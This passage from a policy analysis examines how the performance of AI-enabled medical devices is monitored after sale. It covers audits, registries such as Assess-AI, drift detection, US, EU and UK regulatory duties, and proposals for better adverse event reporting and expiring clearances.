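The most rigorous recent audit is *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It evaluated ARDA, a Google program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and had screened about 600,000 patients in India. American ophthalmologists regraded images from 4,537 of these patients, about 1 percent of patients at 45 sites, who were chosen at random whether or not ARDA had flagged them.

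Of the 3,941 patients with usable photographs, 146 had severe disease, and ARDA's sensitivity for it was 97 percent (95 percent confidence interval 92.6 to 99.2). ARDA graded the few severe cases it missed as moderate, so those patients still received a referral. This is good evidence that the program worked well on average, which an absence of complaints could not have provided.

The audit was less suited to finding drift. It covered four and a half years, with fewer than three severe cases a month and about three per site in total, so it could have missed a temporary fall in sensitivity or poor performance at a single site. It also took up specialists' time, since they had to regrade about 31 images for every severe case.

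Another audit had much worse results. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared a commercial program's output with radiology reports that radiologists had reviewed again. The two disagreed completely in 52.3 percent of cases and partly in 31.7 percent. By contrast, the FDA's page for lung CT detection software showed no adverse event reports. The comparison also covered the size and type of each nodule, so the 52.3 percent is not a miss rate. The study looked at only one company's product and did not calculate sensitivity or specificity.

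A third audit examined Aidoc's program for detecting brain bleeds, using 332,809 head scans, according to AuntMinnie's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*. The team rechecked the images and reports of 200 of the 13,569 scans that the program had flagged. Because the sample included only flagged scans, it can show how often alerts are wrong but not how many bleeds the program missed. *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection* reports that performance varied with scanner type, image artifacts and clinical context, which a hospital could use to decide where to look first for errors.

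Some of the most useful monitoring doesn't involve diagnoses. The Mayo Clinic runs 17 imaging algorithms it developed itself, and began monitoring them in earnest in 2024. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic alerts for technical failures, weekly counts of how often each algorithm runs, and a yearly review that includes users' opinions.

The weekly counts showed that two algorithms had stopped running. The first, which maps nerve pathways in the brain, stopped because someone had changed the label on a type of MRI scan and the hospital's system no longer recognized the scans it should send. The second, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped because a change in the hospital's computer systems had cut off its supply of images. Neither algorithm had produced a wrong result for anyone to report. Before the monitoring began, the clinic often learned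 of such problems from radiologists who were missing their results.

These checks cost little compared with regrading images, although the clinic does not report their cost and few hospitals have comparable technical staff. They are also weak evidence of accuracy, because an algorithm can run the expected number of times and still give wrong results.

### Pooling cases in a registry

Small hospitals have too few cases to measure sensitivity on their own. A hospital with two confirmed cases a month would need almost three years to collect 69. Fifty such hospitals together could collect that many in three weeks, if they used the same program and recorded diagnoses in the same way. But if sensitivity fell by ten points at only one of the 50, the average would fall by 0.2 points, so a registry also has to compare the hospitals with one another.

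ACR's Assess-AI is a registry of this kind. According to the *Assess-AI FAQs*, each site removes nearly all identifying information, then submits the AI program's results, the radiologists' reports, scan details and patient demographics. A large language model processes each report to determine, for example, whether the radiologist found a bleed. The registry then calculates how often the program's results match the reports, and compares the site with similar sites and a national benchmark. It covers at least 12 uses of AI, including the detection of large vessel occlusions.

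Fees range from $1,500 for a practice with up to five radiologists and five locations to $12,500 for one with more than 55 of each, plus a one-time $500 registration fee for newcomers. The fees don't include staff time. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, expect sites to need most of that time when they join, upgrade a scanner or change a software version. A site can review its agreement rate every month and open the cases in which the program and the report disagree.

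Coombs and colleagues illustrate the registry's value with hypothetical examples, such as a scanner upgrade that lowers the agreement rate. They give no figures for real faults detected, so it is too early to say how many faults the registry detects that adverse event reports miss.

The method also depends on how well a language model can read reports, which Flanders and colleagues examined. Two radiologists read 1,726 of the reports in the study and judged 14 percent too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. On the rest, the best of the nine language models correctly classified 85 percent of the reports that described a bleed and 72 percent of those that did not. Most of these were difficult cases in which the language models had disagreed with the bleed detector, so the models probably do better on ordinary reports. A common error was mistaking scalp swelling for bleeding inside the skull.

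The choice of language model also changed the bleed detector's apparent performance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the detector scored 0.52 when GPT-4o alone read the reports and 0.57 when the researchers used the majority verdict of all nine models. A registry that switched language models could therefore record a change in the detector's performance even if the detector had not changed. The registry could guard against this by running the old and new models on the same reports for a while.

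Hospitals can pool their results without handing over patient data. In federated monitoring, each hospital analyzes its own cases and shares only the totals. The FDA lists this among its research projects in *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*.

### Monitoring without diagnoses

A hospital can often see that its images have changed long before it knows whether the program has become less accurate. It can compare the scanner model, slice thickness or average patient age with earlier months. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats a shift in the data and a loss of performance as separate questions with separate statistical tests, since only the test for lost performance requires diagnoses.

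A change in the images does not necessarily make a program perform worse. Prathapan and colleagues applied a noise-reducing filter to mammograms from women without cancer, as a clinic might do after a software upgrade. The specificity of a cancer detection model rose from 83.7 to 87.6 percent, and a CUSUM detected the change in about four days. An alarm based on the images alone could not have shown whether the model's performance had improved or worsened. Even with the higher specificity, the model was not clearly better overall, because the experiment did not measure whether the filter also caused the model to miss some cancers.

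In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues tested a more complete system at two NHS trusts in Britain. The study was a simulation that used 1,462 stored chest X-rays and two commercial programs. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

At the first trust, the system flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and about 90 percent of these had a quality problem, such as a badly positioned patient. Finding these problems is useful for improving images, but the number flagged is not evidence of drift, because the team had set the cutoff so that close to a tenth of X-rays would exceed it even if nothing had changed.

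The system also tracked how often each program reported each finding, after adjusting for age and sex. It raised four alarms, including one for a program that had begun to report masses in the middle of the chest more often. Without diagnoses, nobody can tell which of the four were real. Each chart had about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, so a hospital that ran 40 charts should expect about two false alarms.

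The study also tracked how often four junior radiologists at the second trust accepted the AI's output. According to its statistical model, the rate rose from about 71 percent of cases in the first session to 83 percent in the tenth. The radiologists may have learned when to trust the program, or may have stopped checking it carefully. None of the four changed enough to set off an individual alarm, and no adverse event report would record such a gradual change.

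The study did not measure costs. It also lost the second trust's records of images and AI output, because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days, before the team had extracted them. A hospital that investigates an alarm months later could lose its evidence in the same way.

Another approach is to compare the deployed model's results with those of other models. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to detect brain bleeds and compared their results with those of an FDA-cleared program on 2,919 scans. Disagreement between the five models and the program alerts a radiologist to look more closely. The program was wrong on 592 scans, and all five models agreed with it on 138 of those (23 percent). These were mostly very subtle bleeds or features that looked like bleeds, which are also the cases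 a radiologist is most likely to get wrong.

The second opinion was also less useful where bleeds were rare. When only 5 percent of patients had a bleed, checking the program's negative results improved accuracy by 0.4 percent and raised unnecessary doubts about 1.4 percent of cases. The five models also needed about 10,000 training scans before improvements leveled off, so a small hospital could not easily build such a system for every program it uses.

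### Why passive reports are still needed

Active monitoring is poor at finding rare harms. If a fault affects one scan in 100,000, a random audit of 1,000 scans has only about a 1 percent chance of including an affected scan. An adverse event report can reveal such a fault even if it has hurt someone at only one hospital.

Monitoring also measures only what someone has thought to measure. The heart monitor that displayed "normal sinus rhythm" during five users' heart attacks could have passed an accuracy audit, because the danger was in how people understood the message. The problem became known because someone described what had happened. The same is true of the radiotherapy programs that calculated correctly from wrong information.

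Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, make a similar case by comparing AI with drugs. Drug trials rarely include more than 3,000 people, so regulators rely on reports from patients and doctors to find rare side effects. Automatic logs of an AI program record each step of its operation but often omit the clinical situation and its users' difficulties. The researchers recommend that a report include the software version, the other systems that supplied or processed the data, the working conditions and the sequence of events. Investigators can then test one component at a time to find the cause.

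The two methods work best together. At the Mayo Clinic, staff kept reporting that an algorithm for outlining arteries in the head and neck had failed, and each failure looked like a separate problem. When Cook and colleagues combined the reports with the log for the yearly review, they found that most of the failures came from new CT scanners that produced larger images with thinner slices. The median time to prepare a case was 19 minutes when the algorithm worked and 44 minutes when it failed. The clinic stopped sending those images to the algorithm and began developing a version that could handle them.

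## Who must monitor, and proposals for change

US device law leaves most surveillance after sale to the manufacturer, along with most decisions about how to do it. No FDA rule requires hospitals to track how often their algorithms run or to compare the results with later diagnoses, though some of the hospitals in these audits did. European and British law is more specific, but much of the information it generates is not public.

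### What US law requires

Every device manufacturer must run a quality management system, and since February 2026 the FDA's rules for these systems have followed an international standard, ISO 13485. According to a trade group quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, companies must collect feedback, handle complaints, control products that do not meet specifications, and use postmarket surveillance to make improvements.

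These duties apply to AI-enabled devices, but they do not set how often a company must measure a model's sensitivity, or on how many patients. The maker of a stroke program could handle complaints well and still know little about the blockages its program misses, because few users complain about them. The company keeps the resulting files, which FDA inspectors can ask to see but the public cannot.

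The FDA can demand more from some companies. Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can order a surveillance study of a Class II or III device on any of four grounds:

- A failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.
- The FDA expects significant use in children.
- The device stays in the body for more than a year.
- The device supports or sustains life outside a hospital or similar facility.

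The manufacturer has 30 days to propose a plan and must start the study within 15 months of the order. The FDA lists these studies and their status online.

The FDA has used this power mainly for physical products, such as metal hip implants and surgical mesh. The last three grounds fit few AI-enabled devices; only six of the 903 that Ren and colleagues studied were implants, for example. The first ground could cover a stroke program, but the FDA would have to decide that its failure was likely enough to cause serious harm, even though a radiologist also reads every scan.

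The agency can also make a study a condition of premarket approval, but only 21 of the 1,614 entries on its AI list (1.3 percent) went through premarket approval. Most of the list consists of Class II devices, for which the agency can include surveillance among the special controls for a device type. That requirement would then apply to every manufacturer of that type, without a separate order for each.

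Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but they have no duty under the reporting rules to look for a decline in performance.

### The FDA's two requests for advice

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the topics included metrics, monitoring tools, data sources and the events that should trigger a reassessment. MedTech Dive reported that the agency received more than 100 comments.

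In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Such devices can accept open-ended questions, give varying answers, and change when an outside company updates the model they rely on. No device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive.

In the paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterward. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes three possible parts of a monitoring program:

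- The manufacturer periodically repeats a set of tests, with the pass marks fixed in advance.
- Clinicians periodically review a sample of real inputs and outputs.
- The manufacturer watches for drift in the patients, the data or the components of the model.

Repeating a fixed test can show that an update has damaged the model, but not that the model does worse on a hospital's new scanner, because the test cases stay the same. Reviewing enough real cases can reveal that drop in performance.

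The earlier example shows what the FDA would gain and risk from the exchange. The program found 27 of 30 cases before sale, so its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 74 to 97 percent. If hospitals then checked another 300 cases and the program found 270, the range would narrow to roughly 86 to 93 percent. But if the true sensitivity were only 75 percent, the program would miss about 75 of those 300 patients, 45 more than a program with 90 percent sensitivity would miss. Early monitoring would limit the harm only if someone acted on the results before all 300 cases were in.

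The FDA also asks who should do the monitoring. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies among the candidates. A manufacturer that builds on another company's model may not control when that model changes. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks whether contracts or technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to such changes.

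None of this is policy yet. FDA states on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is not guidance and does not address whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Lenz, a device regulation specialist at a law firm, thinks the ideas for controls after sale may need them (*Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). Lenz also notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed some uncertainty before sale in return for later data, but that the agency has been reluctant to do so in practice.

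### Guidance and staff

Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, include finishing its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life and drafting guidance on generative AI. These are goals rather than deadlines, and one of the seven documents listed for completion is left over from the previous year. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019 and that key guidance took years to follow.

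The agency has also lost some of the people it would need for this work. Reuters interviewed five current and former FDA scientists for an investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News. They said about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one imaging and software unit were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. These AI scientists had tested whether algorithms failed in various clinical situations or got worse over time. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which later led work on the generative AI paper, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said the workload of some device reviewers had nearly doubled.

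A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI-enabled devices as to other products and is still recruiting experts in AI and digital health. The article does not identify a faulty device that the FDA cleared because of the cuts. But an agency with fewer specialists will find it harder to check monitoring results, and the exchange in the discussion paper depends on those checks.

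### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyze data on a device throughout its life. For devices in Class IIa or higher, they must also write periodic safety update reports, at least every two years for Class IIa and every year for Classes IIb and III. Most diagnostic software falls into one of these classes. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (Weissflog, Keller and colleagues, 2025) lists three brain bleed programs certified under the current regulation, all in Class IIb.

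A periodic report must include sales volume, an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. Manufacturers therefore have to estimate the denominator that MAUDE lacks. But these reports go to regulators or to notified bodies, the organizations that certify devices in Europe, and the public cannot read them.

European manufacturers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, and 2 for a serious threat to public health. The usual US limit is 30 days.

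The regulation also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. This rule suits a gradual rise in missed blockages better than the US malfunction test, which is applied to one event at a time. It still depends on the manufacturer learning about the misses, and a company that waits for complaints may never see the trend.

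The field safety notice is the main European record that outsiders can read. Ren and colleagues had to collect these notices from regulators' websites in 18 countries. They started with 909 matches, kept 686 that concerned the devices themselves, and had 179 left after removing duplicates.

EUDAMED, the EU's central device database, should eventually make this easier. When Weissflog and colleagues searched it for brain bleed software, they found no comprehensive results, and the European Commission confirmed in October 2023 that it lacked detailed public information on AI tools for radiology. Four of its six modules, including the one for registering devices, became mandatory in May 2026, but the module for incidents and safety notices did not.

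The EU's AI Act adds a duty closer to active monitoring. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's life. A device manufacturer can build this into its existing surveillance plan. Article 26 requires hospitals and other organizations that use high-risk systems to monitor them, tell the provider about risks, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

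These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. A month later, it proposed removing medical devices from the direct scope of most of the Act's high-risk rules, which could matter more than the delay.

Great Britain introduced postmarket rules in June 2025. They resemble the European ones, with surveillance plans, periodic reports, a 15-day limit for reporting most serious incidents and a duty to report trends. But Britain still classifies devices under older rules that put some diagnostic software in Class I. Manufacturers of such software need to update their surveillance reports only every three years, and they give them to the MHRA on request instead of publishing them.

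The public can read only some of the records that these laws produce:

| Record | Who receives or holds it | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|
| US adverse event report | FDA | Yes, with some details removed |
| US complaint and feedback files | Manufacturer, and FDA inspectors on request | No |
| Surveillance study under a Section 522 order | FDA | Its status and some results |
| EU or British periodic safety report | Manufacturer, certifying body or regulator | No |
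| EU or British field safety notice | Users and regulators | Usually, on regulators' websites |
| AI Act monitoring plan | Manufacturer, as part of its technical file | No |

Researchers can read about individual events in the United States and corrective actions in Europe, but they cannot see the routine performance data that would put either in context.

### Manufacturers and hospitals each point to the other

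Device companies mostly told the FDA in 2025 that existing rules were enough. AdvaMed, their largest US lobby group, argued that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed had taken a similar position on generative AI earlier that year, while the American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its procedures.

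AdvaMed is right that no single method suits every device. An MRI scanner that uses a model to sharpen images does not need the same checks as a program that looks for cancer. But the existing quality rules have been in force in some form for decades without producing public evidence of how well most deployed models perform.

The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models may not need postmarket monitoring, MedTech Dive reported. But drift can make a model worse even if no one changes it.

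Hospitals want monitoring but think manufacturers should be responsible for it. According to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), hospitals often cannot see how a model works, and rural hospitals may not have the staff to monitor one. The association wants standards for vendors that include performance metrics, thresholds for further evaluation, and a duty to keep users informed. The American College of Surgeons also wants vendors to do the monitoring.

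Neither manufacturers nor hospitals can easily monitor a device alone. The manufacturer knows the model and can combine results from many customers, but it lacks patients' later diagnoses. The hospital has those diagnoses but often too few cases. It would be sensible for hospitals to supply outcomes in a standard form and for manufacturers to pay for the analysis, with a registry or another independent body checking the results. Small hospitals would still need help with the staff time required to supply the data.

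The hospital association also asks the FDA not to apply monitoring rules to exempt decision support software, arguing that some of these tools are used for only a few months. That would save effort on minor tools. But Epic's sepsis model had no clearance file either, and it took outside researchers to show how poorly the first version worked.

Patients who wrote to the FDA wanted more than accuracy figures. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient advocacy group, asked for measures of extra appointments, delayed care, confusion and distress. Comparing a program's output with the diagnosis would not necessarily reveal any of these.

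### Liability, privacy and delay

A company or hospital that measures performance may create evidence against itself. If a hospital finds that the sensitivity of its stroke-detection software has fallen from 81 to 70 percent and keeps using the software while it investigates, a patient harmed in the meantime could cite the finding in court. Under US rules, an adverse event report is not an admission of fault. Lawmakers could give monitoring results similar protection without keeping them secret, so that manufacturers would have less reason to avoid monitoring.

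Monitoring raises privacy concerns because someone has to link each output to a patient's later diagnosis. However, the main US health privacy rule already allows hospitals to share patient information with a manufacturer for postmarket surveillance of its product. Registries and federated monitoring avoid sharing most identifying details, but they make it harder to examine an individual scan to find out why the program failed.

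The strongest practical objection may be delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, and that sharp boundaries between risk categories could lead companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. If a fix for a known fault has to wait for more paperwork, patients may be worse off than with no rule. Change control plans can reduce this delay for changes the manufacturer has foreseen.

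The FDA will have conflicting advice to consider. It received more than 500 comments on the generative AI paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Better adverse event reports

The easiest proposal to carry out is to add fields to the adverse event form, including one that marks a device as AI-enabled and one for its software version. Researchers could then find the relevant reports without searching by product name, and see whether problems began after an update. The FDA and manufacturers would have to change their reporting systems, but filling in the version should then take little work because a manufacturer usually knows which one a customer has.

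The FDA should fill in the AI field itself, using the device's identifier, rather than rely on reporters. A nurse who reports a faulty scanner may not know whether it contains a machine learning model. Even an AI field completed by the FDA would not show whether the model caused the event.

The American Hospital Association suggests more ambitious fields, for algorithmic stability and for differences between the training data and the patients a device serves. These would be much harder to complete, because someone who reports a missed blockage usually has no access to the training data. The fields would probably stay empty, as the location field did in all 943 reports in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*.

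Reporting an error could also take a single click. A radiologist would press a button in the image viewer, and the software would attach the version, the output, the time and a reference to the scan. Hospitals and vendors would have to connect their systems, and someone would have to remove patient details and filter out trivial complaints.

The button would help only after someone had noticed the error. In the middle column of the earlier example, staff traced 100 of 1,000 misses to the software and reported ten. If they used the button to report all 100, reports would rise tenfold, but 900 misses would still go unreported. Hospitals with the button would also appear to have worse software than hospitals without it, so the counts would be unreliable for comparing products.

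### Quarterly reports on changes

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* proposes that manufacturers report to the FDA every three months if they have significantly updated a model's training data or if the conditions of its use have changed substantially. It also recommends that manufacturers check whether similar patients get similar results, and that the FDA consult industry before recommending benchmarks.

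A report on the stroke program might state that the manufacturer had added 5,000 scans to the training data and that hospitals had begun using the program on patients over 85. MAUDE would not record either change today. The FDA could use these reports to decide which devices to examine more closely.

The workload would depend on what counts as a substantial change. If every entry on the September 2026 list needed a report each quarter, the FDA would receive 6,456 a year. The real number would be lower, since many products would have no changes to report, but the study's proposal encourages companies to report when in doubt. That could make important changes harder to find among routine ones.

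A larger weakness is that manufacturers often do not know how conditions have changed. A hospital may replace a scanner without telling the company that supplied its stroke software. According to the study, some changes will escape notice, and the best option is to encourage monitoring. Quarterly reports would be more useful if they also included measured performance, but to measure it, companies would need diagnoses from their customers.

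### Labels that describe the tested patients

The same study supports labels modeled on food labels, an idea it credits to the legal scholar Sara Gerke. A label would tell users which patient groups the manufacturer used to train and test the model. If the tests included only white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a doctor in California would have reason to be careful about using the program for young Black women.

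Labeling new devices should be fairly cheap, because the manufacturer already has its test data. Labeling older devices could cost more if the company never recorded its patients' characteristics. By the time the study appeared in 2025, the US office that oversees health record software had finalized a rule requiring similar information about predictive tools in certified systems.

A label cannot detect drift or prove that a program works badly in an untested group. It may also have little effect on behavior. At least one user put off going to the hospital during a heart attack despite the warning in the heart monitor's labeling. Labels would probably help most when a hospital is choosing a product or planning a local test, since the people making those decisions have time to read them.

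### Clearances that expire

Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer provides confirmatory data. This would give companies a much stronger incentive to provide it than a label or a voluntary registry would. It would probably require a change in the law, because 510(k) clearances have no expiration date.

The proposal could create considerable work for companies and the FDA. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90 percent to within five percentage points, a company would need roughly 140 patients with the disease. That means 1,400 scans if one in ten shows the disease, or 14,000 if one in a hundred does. A large company could collect these quickly, but a small one with few hospital customers might lose its clearance even if its product was good. If all 335 authorizations from 2025 expired after three years, the FDA would have to review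 335 sets of new evidence in 2028 on top of its normal applications.

Choosing a deadline would also be difficult. Lee's team does not specify one, but its estimates imply that about four-fifths of the devices recalled within five years are first recalled within three. A three-year deadline would come too late to prevent most of those recalls, while a one-year deadline might not leave enough time to collect good evidence.

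The case for expiring clearances also relies partly on the link between missing validation and recalls, and hardware may explain much of that link. A sensible place to start would be standalone programs that could cause serious harm and had only a small test before sale. Hospitals would need notice before a clearance lapsed so they could arrange a replacement.

### A shared US and European database

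Ren and colleagues call for a unified surveillance framework but do not explain how it would work. One version would be a joint database that links US adverse event reports, US recalls and European safety notices by device.

Their results show why this could help. Of the 77 devices with a record in MAUDE or the European notices, 36 appeared only in MAUDE, 25 only in the European notices and 16 in both. A search of MAUDE alone would have missed about a third of them.

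Regulators already share a set of problem codes, which would make combining their records easier. They would still have to match products whose names or versions differ between countries, and remove repeated notices. They would also need to count each type of record separately, because a European notice about a correction is not a report of an injury, and a combined count would have no clear meaning.

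Confidentiality could be the hardest part, because the most valuable European records are the periodic safety reports, and manufacturers may regard the estimates of use in them as trade secrets. Without those estimates, researchers could use a database to find more problems but still could not tell how often devices fail. Regulators could publish usage in broad ranges, such as 100,000 to 500,000 scans a year, which would give researchers a rough denominator for failure rates without revealing exact sales.

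### Medical reporting as a model for other AI

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics and other experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, recommends adverse event reporting for the most advanced general-purpose AI models and draws on medical reporting as an example. It favors a mix of mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users, much like MAUDE. Unlike most device manufacturers, developers that run models on their own servers can count how often people use them. But users would still report only the harms they noticed and connected with the model, so a system that copied MAUDE without adding direct measurement would miss many of the same kinds of failure.
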